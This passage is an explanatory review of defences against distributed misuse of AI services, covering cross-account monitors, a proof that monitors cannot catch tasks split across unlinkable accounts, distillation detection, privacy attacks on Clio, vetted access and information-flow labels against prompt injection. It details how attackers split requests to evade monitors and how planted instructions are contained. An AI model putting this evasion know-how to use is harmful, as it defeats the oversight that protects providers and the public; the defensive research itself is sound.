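| 100 | Cross-account, looser threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts helped at both ratios. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the gain was about 11 percentage points, which is five or six attacks out of 50, so its exact size is uncertain. The standard monitor did much better here than in a preliminary comparison, where it caught about 20% of distributed attacks, so its performance against them depends heavily on the set-up.

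Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. This can't be confirmed from the table, because the false-positive rates differ between the two ratios. But it is plausible, since each cluster would contain more requests from innocent people.

The cross-account monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Part of that improvement may come from its higher recall, because the researchers counted each missed attack as if the monitor had detected it at the very end.

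### What the false-positive rate means at scale

If a service handled a million benign conversations and 100 campaigns, the cross-account monitor would catch about 66 campaigns and wrongly refuse something in 14,700 benign conversations, at the rates measured with 100 times more benign traffic. That is roughly 220 disrupted conversations for each campaign caught.

The two rates measure different things, because a campaign can include many conversations. If the monitor flagged one conversation in each of the 66 campaigns, only 66 of its 14,766 flags would be correct, or 0.4%. If each campaign had ten conversations and the monitor flagged all ten, 660 of 15,360 flags would be correct, or 4.3%. In both cases, the monitor would have caught the same 66 campaigns.

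Even 66 is probably optimistic, because a hundred campaigns of ten conversations each would put 1,000 harmful conversations in a million, a tenth of the concentration in the test.

A standard monitor set to the same false-positive rate would catch about 55 campaigns, so comparing accounts would catch 11 more without any extra false refusals. But 14,700 flags would still be too many for a service that wants a person to check each one, because at five minutes per flag the reviews would take 1,225 hours.

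The 1.47% also comes mostly from ordinary software and web tasks, so the rate could be higher for security professionals, whose daily work resembles the attacks.

### Two months of red-teaming

Brown and colleagues also had six people try to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and cluster assignments. Over two months, they made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

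The system sometimes put related requests into different clusters, which delayed the second model's review. Ambiguous texts also stayed in the clusters' lists too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers let the monitor draw on several related clusters at once, and had it remove duplicates and rank the remaining texts by how suspicious they were.

Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attempt under different user IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Someone who arrives with a working method would leave less of this evidence than testers who are still experimenting, who leave a lot. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

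### Comparing every request

The system in *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each request with all the stored ones. It doesn't use the second model or any account information.

TwinGate uses two embedding models. One is an ordinary model that detects when a request nearly repeats an earlier one, so that TwinGate can reuse its earlier decision. The researchers trained the other to place parts of the same harmful task close together, even when their subjects differ, and to keep harmless requests away from them. TwinGate blocks a new request if this model places it close enough to any stored request.

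In tests on unfamiliar tasks, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The second figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.47% from Brown and colleagues, who counted conversations instead of requests. At TwinGate's upper limit of 0.2% per request, a conversation of ten harmless requests would have about a 2% chance of at least one wrong block if errors were independent. On average, the first block came between the second and third part of a task, so the user would already have received one or two answers.

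The system can process more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors, but it needs a lot of memory. One processor with 40 GB can hold about six million past requests, so its memory would fill up in about an hour at that speed. A service could use more processors or merge similar old requests. Merging preserved most of the performance when the store held a quarter of the traffic, but performance fell sharply when it held only a tenth.

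Neither design solves the problem of accounts that a service cannot link. In a later study, Sun and colleagues found that TwinGate and an adaptation of Brown's monitor stopped no attacks spread across such accounts when false blocks were kept within set limits.

### When ordinary users look coordinated

Simulated traffic may understate how often innocent users resemble a coordinated campaign. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, instead used real chat records to look for groups of accounts collecting a model's answers for distillation. Khilar cites one such campaign that Anthropic traced to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

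Ordinary users also form groups. Students with the same homework ask the same questions, and a company's scripts may send similar requests from several accounts. Khilar argues that a monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week.

Monitoring across accounts can catch some campaigns. When 50 accounts sent questions on a narrow subject from public training datasets, the monitor caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught essentially none. But groups of three or ten accounts that were only running a public maths test to measure the model's ability sent requests that looked just like distillation, and they set off one detector in about 80% of weeks.

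Scale was a greater obstacle. Campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts in the main tests, whereas 50 campaign accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

The flagged groups could still help an investigator. In the development tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts in a flagged group belonged to the campaign, but the group included only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. When the monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it could recover nearly all of the campaign's accounts, although this test used ideal thresholds and assumed that the campaign's size was known. A service might identify those first accounts through payment records, network records or identity checks.

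### The privacy cost of comparing users

To compare accounts, a service has to keep messages from different users and analyse them together, though nearly all of those users have done nothing wrong. In Brown and colleagues' design, a mildly suspicious conversation can stay in a cluster's list, and the second model may read it again when someone else makes a similar request. TwinGate stores a representation of every request, and its developers acknowledge that keeping user data indefinitely would violate privacy principles.

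*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool of the same name for studying how people use Claude, an early attempt to find patterns across users without exposing individuals. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model describe each remaining group. A final check removes any group whose description contains private information. Analysts read the remaining descriptions without seeing the conversations.

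In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of Clio's final descriptions contained private information. Clio costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations, but it analyses samples of past traffic and cannot block a request as it arrives.

Clio found abuse that wasn't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators removed the accounts after finding that they were coordinated.

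For safety work, however, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group sizes and final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. The tool probably could not serve this purpose otherwise. If it discarded every group with fewer than 50 accounts, it would miss a campaign run from twelve, and staff could not ban accounts they could not identify. Differential privacy would not help either, since investigators need to find particular people.

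Privacy in the safety version therefore depends mainly on who can see the results. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic limits access to a small number of staff and takes no automatic action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone. The second rule also protects innocent users whose requests resemble a campaign. Anthropic also discloses in a help page for users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, that safety results can be linked to accounts.

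The research version, which keeps all its protections, may not be completely secure either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the live system. The attacker would have to add conversations without knowing when Anthropic would take its sample, and the sample would have to include enough of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that testers from Imperial College London spent two weeks with data from Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit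 doesn't rule out their attack, because it didn't cover attackers who plant large numbers of conversations. The audit also covered only data that Anthropic shares with outside researchers and excluded Anthropic's internal use of the tool from its threat model, so it provides no evidence about the privacy of safety investigations.

Anthropic has also published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and investigations had identified them. A count of bans can't show how many campaigns the company missed or how many innocent users its staff investigated. According to the 2024 paper on Clio, Anthropic leaves some customers out of its safety analysis, including trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain and therefore can't compare across accounts.

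## What monitoring can achieve when accounts cannot be linked

The cross-account monitors had to use the content of requests to infer which accounts were working together. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues studied what a monitor can achieve when attackers split a task across accounts that the service cannot link. They proved how well a monitor that reads requests perfectly could do, then tested eight practical monitors on split tasks.

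### Who asks and who receives

Sun and colleagues distinguish a linkable group, a set of requests that a service can tie together, from an *access coalition*, a party that can pool all the answers it receives. The service sees only the groups, but a task split across requests succeeds when one coalition collects every piece.

The group of requests that a monitor judges together can include more or less than the requests of one coalition. Anthropic traced a grant application for virus research to a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that judged the account's history as a whole would have combined all these customers' requests. In another case, the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and saved at least some of the answers. It used 5,380 accounts, so a monitor that judged each account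 separately would have had about six requests a day to judge from each.

### Two worlds with the same log

The service's log is the same whether one outsider asks the three kettle questions about the hall, the adverts and the shops' stock and works out the launch date from the answers, or three colleagues ask one question each and never share the answers.

Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can distinguish these worlds from the log, however much computing power it has. If the monitor makes random choices, the proof uses the same random numbers in both worlds. The monitor receives the same first request in each, so it makes the same decision. The history before the second request is then also the same, so the second decision is too, and this continues through the last request. If the monitor allows all three questions, the date leaks in one world and nothing leaks in the other.

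Reading the draft answers doesn't help the monitor distinguish the two worlds, because the model would write the same answers in both. Embeddings, suspicion scores and the model's internal activity don't help either, because the service computes them from the requests. An output filter can still make an answer less useful, but it can't identify who will combine that answer with others.

This proves that both worlds are possible, but one may still be more likely than the other. For example, three new accounts that ask their questions within a minute of each other probably belong to one person, and Sun and colleagues let the monitor use such clues. Their numerical bound needs a stronger assumption, which they call *role exchangeability*: nothing the service can see makes any one request for a given piece more likely than the others to be the attacker's.

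### The cost of stopping one attempt

Suppose the outsider needs all three answers and gets one chance to ask each question. Ten colleagues also ask about the hall, four about the adverts and 25 about the stock. The service can stop the outsider by refusing any one of the questions, but it then has to refuse everyone who asks that question. Refusing the question about adverts affects the fewest colleagues, four.

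If the service is willing to refuse only one colleague on average, it can refuse all the advert questions with a probability of one in four and otherwise answer everything. The outsider then succeeds 75% of the time. No policy can stop the outsider more often without refusing more colleagues on average, because the service can't block the outsider's question more often than the colleagues' identical ones, and blocking either of the other questions would affect more people.

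The general bound adds up these costs over all the tasks that the service wants to prevent:

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

*B* is the number of benign requests that the service expects to block. *D* is the number it would block if it stopped every task by blocking one piece of each, choosing the piece that affects the fewest benign requests. In the kettle example, *B* is 1 and *D* is 4. The formula assumes that attackers make one attempt, that they have no other way to complete a task and that no two tasks share a piece. It limits the success rate on the least protected task.

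Sun and colleagues apply the bound to 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces, which they call operations. If there is one benign request for each piece, blocking one piece per task also blocks 91 benign requests, so *D* is 91. Full protection therefore blocks 24.9% of the 365 benign requests. A service that can block only 1% of them has a *B* of 3.65, and attackers still succeed about 96% of the time (1 − 3.65/91).

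The actual benchmark has between 10 and 53 benign requests for each piece, 11,393 in all. Full protection requires blocking *D* = 1,998 of them, or 17.5%. If the service can block at most 1%, attack success remains about 94%. A busier service would have to block the same share, because if every kind of benign request doubles, the number it must block doubles too.

A service that wants to stop as many tasks as it can, without protecting all of them equally, can block fewer benign requests by starting with the tasks that require the fewest such blocks. In the benchmark, stopping a quarter of the tasks means blocking 2.2% of benign requests, and stopping half means blocking 5.8%. Overlap between tasks also helps, since one block can disrupt several of them. When Sun and colleagues made 80% of the pieces shared, full protection required blocking 13.4% of benign requests, down from 17.5%.

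### When regular users are recognisable

The service can do much better if its ordinary users keep coming back. Suppose all the benign requests for a given piece come from one regular account, while attackers use new accounts. The service picks one piece per task and refuses the first request for it from any account it hasn't seen before. Each regular account therefore has only its first request refused. In total, the service refuses 91 of the 11,393 benign requests, or 0.80%, and stops every attack.

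If every benign request also comes from a new account, the same rule refuses all requests for the chosen pieces, at a loss of 17.54%. The requests are identical in the two cases, and only the pattern of accounts differs.

Between these extremes, Sun and colleagues randomly distributed the benign requests among accounts in 800 ways. With a 1% budget, the median attack success under the rule was 80%, and 90% of the results fell between 36% and 91%. A company assistant used by the same staff every day is closer to the favourable case than a public service with free registration. Even in a company, the rule refuses requests from new employees and doesn't stop an attacker with a familiar account. Retries weaken the defence further, even where it works well against a single attempt.

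### Building matched requests

To test practical monitors, Sun and colleagues started with 500 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks and used nine of them to develop their procedure. Two commercial models refused all of the remaining 491. The researchers kept the 262 tasks that an open model that no longer refuses requests failed to complete alone but completed after splitting them and getting the pieces from a commercial service. Automatic tests checked each piece and the assembled program.

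They then had models rewrite the request for each piece as an ordinary user might make it, in various languages and settings. They kept a rewritten request only if the service's answer passed the same tests as the attacker's piece. The benchmark consists of the 91 tasks that had at least ten such requests for every piece.

This is a much closer match than in Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, where the harmless questions shared only a subject with the harmful ones. Sun and colleagues also assigned each request for a piece to the attacker in turn, and the others to ordinary users, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising the style of the original attack.

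They set two limits on false blocks: at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary traffic, which came mainly from public chat logs. They chose each monitor's threshold using separate tasks, so some monitors exceeded a limit in the main test.

### Results within the limits

The table shows four of the eight practical monitors, then two reference monitors that use information no real service has. Attackers had one attempt at each piece.

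| Monitor | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptation of Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cumulative monitor, which judges related requests together | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Monitor that matches requests to known pieces | 93.88% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Knows exactly what each request provides | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |
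| Also knows who pools the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cumulative monitor, the best practical method within both limits, stopped only 2.36% of attacks. It blocked 0.65% of the attackers' requests and 0.64% of the matched benign ones, so it was hardly more likely to block an attacker's request than a benign one. The tasks in this test had about four pieces each, so blocking 0.65% of pieces at random would stop about 2.5% of tasks, roughly what the monitor achieved.

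On 11 families of tasks that were new to the monitors, the cumulative monitor held attack success to 2.5% but blocked 65% of the matched benign requests. The monitors that stayed within both limits left attack success at 99% or more. Choosing the thresholds after seeing the results helped only a little. The lowest attack success was then 96% when the monitors were allowed to block 1% of matched requests, and 60% when they were allowed to block 10%.

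### Knowing what a request provides

Misclassified requests explain only part of this failure. Five of the eight practical monitors used scores that distinguished requests for the pieces from ordinary traffic with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99. These scores identified requests for a piece but not whether the requester would combine it with others.

The reference monitor with exact knowledge of every request keeps one record for all accounts and blocks any request that would complete a task. In the kettle example, the three answers together reveal the launch date, so the monitor refuses whoever asks the last question. This stops every attack but also blocks 22.3% of the matched benign requests, because unrelated users often happen to ask for a full set between them. Part of that 22.3% is due to having to decide as requests arrive. With hindsight, blocking about 17.1% would have been enough.

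In a test where attackers used a new account for every piece, a monitor that kept a separate record for each account stopped no attacks and blocked no benign requests, because no single account requested a full set of pieces.

The other reference monitor has the same information about what each request provides, but it also has information about who receives the answers. It blocks only the piece that would complete one coalition's set, so it stops every attack without refusing any benign requests. A better language model could bring a practical monitor closer to the one that has exact information only about the requests, but it could not supply the missing information about who pools the answers.

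### How far the results reach

The comparison between the two reference monitors is stronger evidence than the practical monitors' scores. Four of the practical monitors relied on a small two-billion-parameter model and showed it only the first 400 characters of each request, although a typical matched benign request was more than 6,000 characters long. Nearly all of those benign requests began with background text that filled the whole excerpt, so the excerpt left out the part that said what the user wanted.

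TwinGate had a similar problem. It read only the first 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical request. After the researchers corrected this, it recognised requests for the pieces better, but still no threshold stopped attacks within both limits. A well-built monitor might beat 97.64%. The theorem limits how far it could improve, but only where role exchangeability holds.

In the benchmark, Sun and colleagues rotated the roles so that nothing in a request revealed whether it was the attacker's. That is the right way to test what follows from assuming that attackers' requests look like anyone else's, but it can't show how often the assumption holds. Real attackers may phrase things oddly, work at unusual hours or ask for pieces in a revealing order, or they may be careful to avoid such signs.

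All the tasks were synthetic and involved programming for cyberattacks, and models wrote the matched benign requests. Sun and colleagues had no data on real pooling, because public chat records don't show who combined answers afterwards. They also didn't estimate how many ordinary users of a real service ask for the same pieces as attackers, or how often they return to the same account. The drawbacks of protection depend on both.

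The 1% limit is also a choice. In one of the study's simulations, matched requests made up 0.061% of benign traffic. The exact monitor blocked about a quarter of them on the new task families, which at that share is less than 0.02% of all benign requests. Sun and colleagues report this figure but object to judging a monitor by it, because adding unrelated traffic lowers it for any monitor.

They are right that the average hides the effect on the people affected. A security researcher who asks for such pieces every day would have a quarter of those requests blocked. A company might still accept that for a sufficiently dangerous task, as Anthropic accepts that its Fable safeguards block a large fraction of legitimate biology queries. But the company would first need a list of the forbidden tasks and all their pieces, which the exact monitor was given.

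### Why clustering accounts still helped

Brown and colleagues had more success with a cross-account monitor that also had no information about who controlled the accounts. It caught more campaigns than an ordinary monitor at the same false-positive rate. But the benign conversations in their test came from ordinary coding and web tasks, and they hadn't selected any for requesting the same steps as the attacks. A cluster with several suspicious requests was therefore likely to contain parts of an attack. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, at least ten ordinary users want each piece, so a cluster of similar requests is little help in identifying the attacker.

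TwinGate's earlier success has a similar explanation. The harmless requests in its test didn't have to provide the same things as the harmful ones. Its developers also discarded every harmless request that a safety classifier flagged, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

Clustering can add evidence when few innocent people ask for the same things as the attackers, and it adds less as more of them do. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that their monitor's advantage narrowed as benign traffic grew. They write that the monitor depends on attack fragments leaving repeated, related evidence, and that it doesn't solve distributed misuse. Sun and colleagues adapted the monitor using a different embedding model and a smaller judge, so their version's score of zero doesn't mean that the original would catch nothing.

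Khilar reaches a similar limit for groups of accounts that collect answers for distillation. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like a distillation campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the service tolerates false alarms in a fraction α of weeks. No monitor can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. If such a group appears one week in five and the service tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

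If the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, however, evidence builds up over time. Khilar shows that the best monitor needs about ln(1/α)/g weeks on average, where *g* measures how much the monitor's weekly score tends to differ when a campaign is present. With α at 1%, a *g* of 0.5 means about nine weeks and a *g* of 0.05 means about 92. Such monitoring can help against distillation, which takes a very large number of answers, but not against someone who can collect the four answers they need in an afternoon.

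The large campaigns that companies have exposed also left clues outside the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns totaling more than 16 million exchanges. The company attributed them partly by using IP addresses and other request metadata. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Anthropic detected another, by the Chinese developer MiniMax, while it was still running.

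These accounts could be linked, so the campaigns don't contradict Sun and colleagues' bound. They show that some well-funded attackers fail to hide the connections between their accounts. But a company can only report the campaigns it finds, and those that hid these connections would be the hardest to find.

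## Controlling access and tracking where content came from

A monitor can't tell a caterer from an outsider when both ask the kettle assistant the same question. The company could check who they are before they ask. It could also have the assistant record that an answer came from the launch plan, then refuse to send that answer to anyone who isn't allowed to read the plan. Neither control has to recognise harmful text. Identity checks can work for a public service, but records of origin work only inside a system the defender runs.

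### Vetted access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve some cybersecurity capabilities for vetted users, and OpenAI has similar programmes for biology. Defenders need much of the same help as attackers, so the companies decide partly by who is asking. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (a help page updated in October 2026), OpenAI's overview of its Daybreak programme, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

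| Programme | Who can join | Some of the conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Paid plan, identity or business check, description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that run authorised attacks on their own or clients' systems | Background checks, proof of expertise, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Review together with the US government, at most 25 users |
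| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Research that fits the institution's mission, controls against misuse by insiders |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, healthcare providers, telecoms companies and similar defenders | Google chooses the partners |

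OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how much the access level matters. On tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that attackers could use a flaw in a program, Astra completed 2.4% with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On tasks that imitate an attack to test a company's defences, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Approval doesn't remove every limit, since Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cybersecurity requests.

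These are matched benign requests in practice, and vetting lets the service help some people who ask for this without helping everyone. But a defender without approval gets almost nothing from Astra on the first set of tasks. Since the system card came out, OpenAI has also made reduced refusals on Astra available only through Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. An independent researcher with Daybreak Blue has to use another model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

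Identity checks also make it harder for one person to hold many accounts. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese article on the new checks, one identity document can verify only one organisation with OpenAI every 90 days. One person would therefore need 270 days to verify four organisations with one passport, but four friends with their own passports could do it in an afternoon, and their documents wouldn't show that they planned to share the answers.

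Checking who opens an account doesn't establish who receives the model's output, so OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from passing their access on to customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work. It currently accepts one kind of service, in which the firm's own staff run the model and review the results before the client sees them. OpenAI's biology terms require a named person to watch for insider threats and require the institution to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These rules make someone responsible for a leak, but an approved user can still copy an answer into a private email.

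### Payment, rate limits and enforcement

A rate limit restricts how many requests an account can make in a given time. It works best against attackers who need many answers, but they can spread their requests across many accounts. The accounts that Moonshot used to forward requests to Claude averaged about six requests a day each, so a limit of 50 a day would not have stopped them.

Charging for accounts makes it more expensive to spread questions across many of them. At $20 a month each, Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would have cost $107,600 a month, while four accounts to find the kettle's launch month would cost $80. Neither the price nor the rate limit would do much to stop someone who needs only a few answers.

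*Account-level enforcement* means changing how a service treats an account based on its history. When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically, and sometimes a person looks at it too. The company can then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, suggest applying for trusted access, remove some capabilities or ban the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. This spares most ordinary users the stricter setting, but it has little effect on someone who uses a new account for each piece of a task.

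Enforcement can also punish the wrong people when one business account serves many customers. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole application. That would help with an honest reseller, but a company that resells access in secret has no reason to supply accurate identifiers.

### Objections from access and privacy

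Vetting excludes people who do legitimate work but have the wrong documents, employer or country. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its cybersecurity programme, while Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Anthropic's programme has since opened to individuals. When Google restricted a cybersecurity model to governments and trusted partners in July, it had not published its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

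Applicants may also have little chance to correct a mistake. OpenAI's troubleshooting page says support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. It also says Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI removed some people's access because of its own technical error, then asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had their Claude accounts suspended after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

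The privacy objection is that a service or its contractor ends up holding someone's passport and face scans alongside a record of their questions. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes criticism of how long Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, keeps data. An Anthropic spokesperson said the new policy was meant to let a small group of users with flagged accounts appeal. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it uses the data only to confirm who people are.

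Anthropic's cybersecurity programme also generally requires members to let the company retain their data, although some organisations are exempt. Members join voluntarily, which weakens the objection, but not by much if the ordinary service refuses most of their work.

### Labels that follow the content

In *information-flow control*, every piece of data has a *label* that records who may read it, and anything made from that data inherits the label. The rule for combining labels is simple. If a text draws on several sources, only people who may read all of them may read the text:

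readers(output) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

The system sends the output only if every recipient is in that set. FIDES, a system Costa, Köpf and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies this rule (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

Suppose an AI office assistant can open the personnel file of an employee, Priya. Her manager, Omar, asks it to summarise the file, then to use the summary and the first-aid rota to draft an email to Lena, who organises the rota.

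| Item | Made from | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personnel file | – | Priya, Omar, and Dana from human resources |
| Summary | Personnel file | Priya, Omar and Dana |
| First-aid rota | – | Priya, Omar and Lena |
| Email | Summary and rota | Priya and Omar |

The email reads, "Priya passed her first-aid course in May and can cover Fridays." The assistant can't send it to Lena, because she isn't allowed to read the personnel file it draws on. This decision doesn't depend on the wording. Translating the email or splitting it into ten shorter ones makes no difference, because each new text inherits the same restriction.

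Omar can't send the email unless someone with authority over the file releases it. Dana could check that the sentence reveals nothing about Priya's salary or sick leave, then add Lena to the list of people allowed to read it. Security researchers call this *declassification*.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies labels to agents that read untrusted material. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injections. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL divides the work between two models:

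1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. For Omar, the plan would be to open the file, get a summary, draft the email and send it to Lena.
2. A quarantined model reads the file and writes the summary, but it can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the plan, recording where each value came from and who may read it. It checks these labels before each tool call.

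If someone had planted an instruction in the file to send its contents to a stranger, the quarantined model might try to follow it but couldn't send anything. The interpreter would also block the planned email to Lena because of the label on the summary.

FIDES lets the main model decide each step as it goes. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES can store the data in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the data to another tool without reading it, so the rest of the conversation doesn't inherit the stricter label.

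Sometimes the main model needs part of the content to choose its next step. FIDES can ask a separate model a question with a narrow answer, such as yes or no, and record in the label how little the answer can convey. A company may then allow that answer where it would block free text. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a malicious instruction. This argument is weaker for keeping secrets, because a rule that releases each small answer separately can miss what the answers reveal together, just as a stateless filter can.

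FIDES also guarantees only that restricted data doesn't flow directly into an output. If the assistant opens the leaving-party booking page only for employees who have resigned, anyone who can see which pages it opens may learn who is leaving. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean barring the assistant from most publicly visible actions once it has read anything secret.

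*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) loosens the division between the two models. A helper model that has read untrusted data may still use tools, as long as the labels allow each call. The helper's result comes back sealed, and the main model can't read it without taking on its label.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated workplaces. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it. The averages give each workplace equal weight.

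| Assistant | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With label checks, none of the planted instructions worked, whereas 152 had worked against the ordinary assistant. The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary assistant with the same checks. Someone who currently runs an assistant without checks would lose 34 points by switching to FIDES. Even with the checks turned off, FIDES completed 23.7 points fewer tasks than the ordinary assistant, because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. (The paper's introduction puts that loss at only 6.3%.)

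These defenses reduce task performance less when the agent uses a better model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably lose less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL's performance loss will also shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) already describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent.

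These results are only indirect evidence about keeping secrets. In the tests, FIDES hid data because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential. Many banking tasks failed because they required the assistant to follow instructions in a file, which the policy was designed to prevent. A company that only wanted to protect its personnel files could have far fewer tasks fail, or more if most of its work involved those files.

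### When almost everything is restricted

If Omar next asks the assistant to invite the team for cake on Friday, the invitation may inherit the personnel file's label too, because the file's summary is still in the conversation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that no one can yet reliably trace which inputs a model used for each part of its answer, so a cautious system has to assume the model used all of them. Restrictions then accumulate until almost nobody is allowed to read anything. In the table of Omar's documents, Dana has no access to the rota, so even she can't receive the email about Priya.

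This *over-labelling* can be severe. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 140 cases in which no tracked data had reached the output, and FIDES flagged 94 of them. NeuroTaint, a tracking method the paper introduces, flagged only one. But on another 14 harmless cases, in which several sources overlapped in topic, NeuroTaint flagged all 14 and FIDES flagged nine.

Better system design can slow the spread of labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated groups of agents and found that the system's size and how it divided tools among agents strongly affected how far labels travelled. For instance, giving only one agent access to personnel files should keep the files' label off much of the other agents' work. But the simulations showed that design alone can't prevent the loss, because labels only get stricter until someone releases the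 content.

Another approach, which Costa and colleagues credit to Siddiqui and colleagues, is to work out which inputs influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone. The assistant could rewrite the cake invitation without the personnel file, so the new version wouldn't need the file's label. This can't help with the email about Priya's first-aid course, because that email depends on the file.

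### Who may remove a label

According to *Agent libOS* (2026), a release rule must specify what may be released, by whom, where and when. Dana could approve every email herself, but people who have to approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

Software can do some of the checking. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a checker that reads the outgoing text together with every record that might have contributed to it. If those records included the launch plan, the checker would have a good chance of recognising "Pi Day". But the decision would again depend on judging text, which can go wrong. *Agent libOS* allows such classifiers to block a release or refer it to someone else, but never to approve one. This is safer when a leak would do serious harm, though it leaves more work for people like Dana.

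A clean room has the same structure. The specification is restricted until the reviewer releases it, because the team that wrote it has read the original code. The project's logs record where the material came from, as labels do. A mistaken release is hard to undo in either system. If the reviewer overlooks a trade secret in the specification, everything the second team writes from it will appear unrestricted.

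### Where labels stop

Labels track what a model reads while it works, not what it learned in training. FIDES treats the model itself as public. If the company had trained its assistant on personnel files, the assistant could repeat Priya's salary from memory, and the answer would not be labeled as restricted. For the same reason, labels do little to help a public service withhold dangerous knowledge its model already has. The service has no restricted file to label, so it has to rely on filters, monitoring and control over who can use the model.

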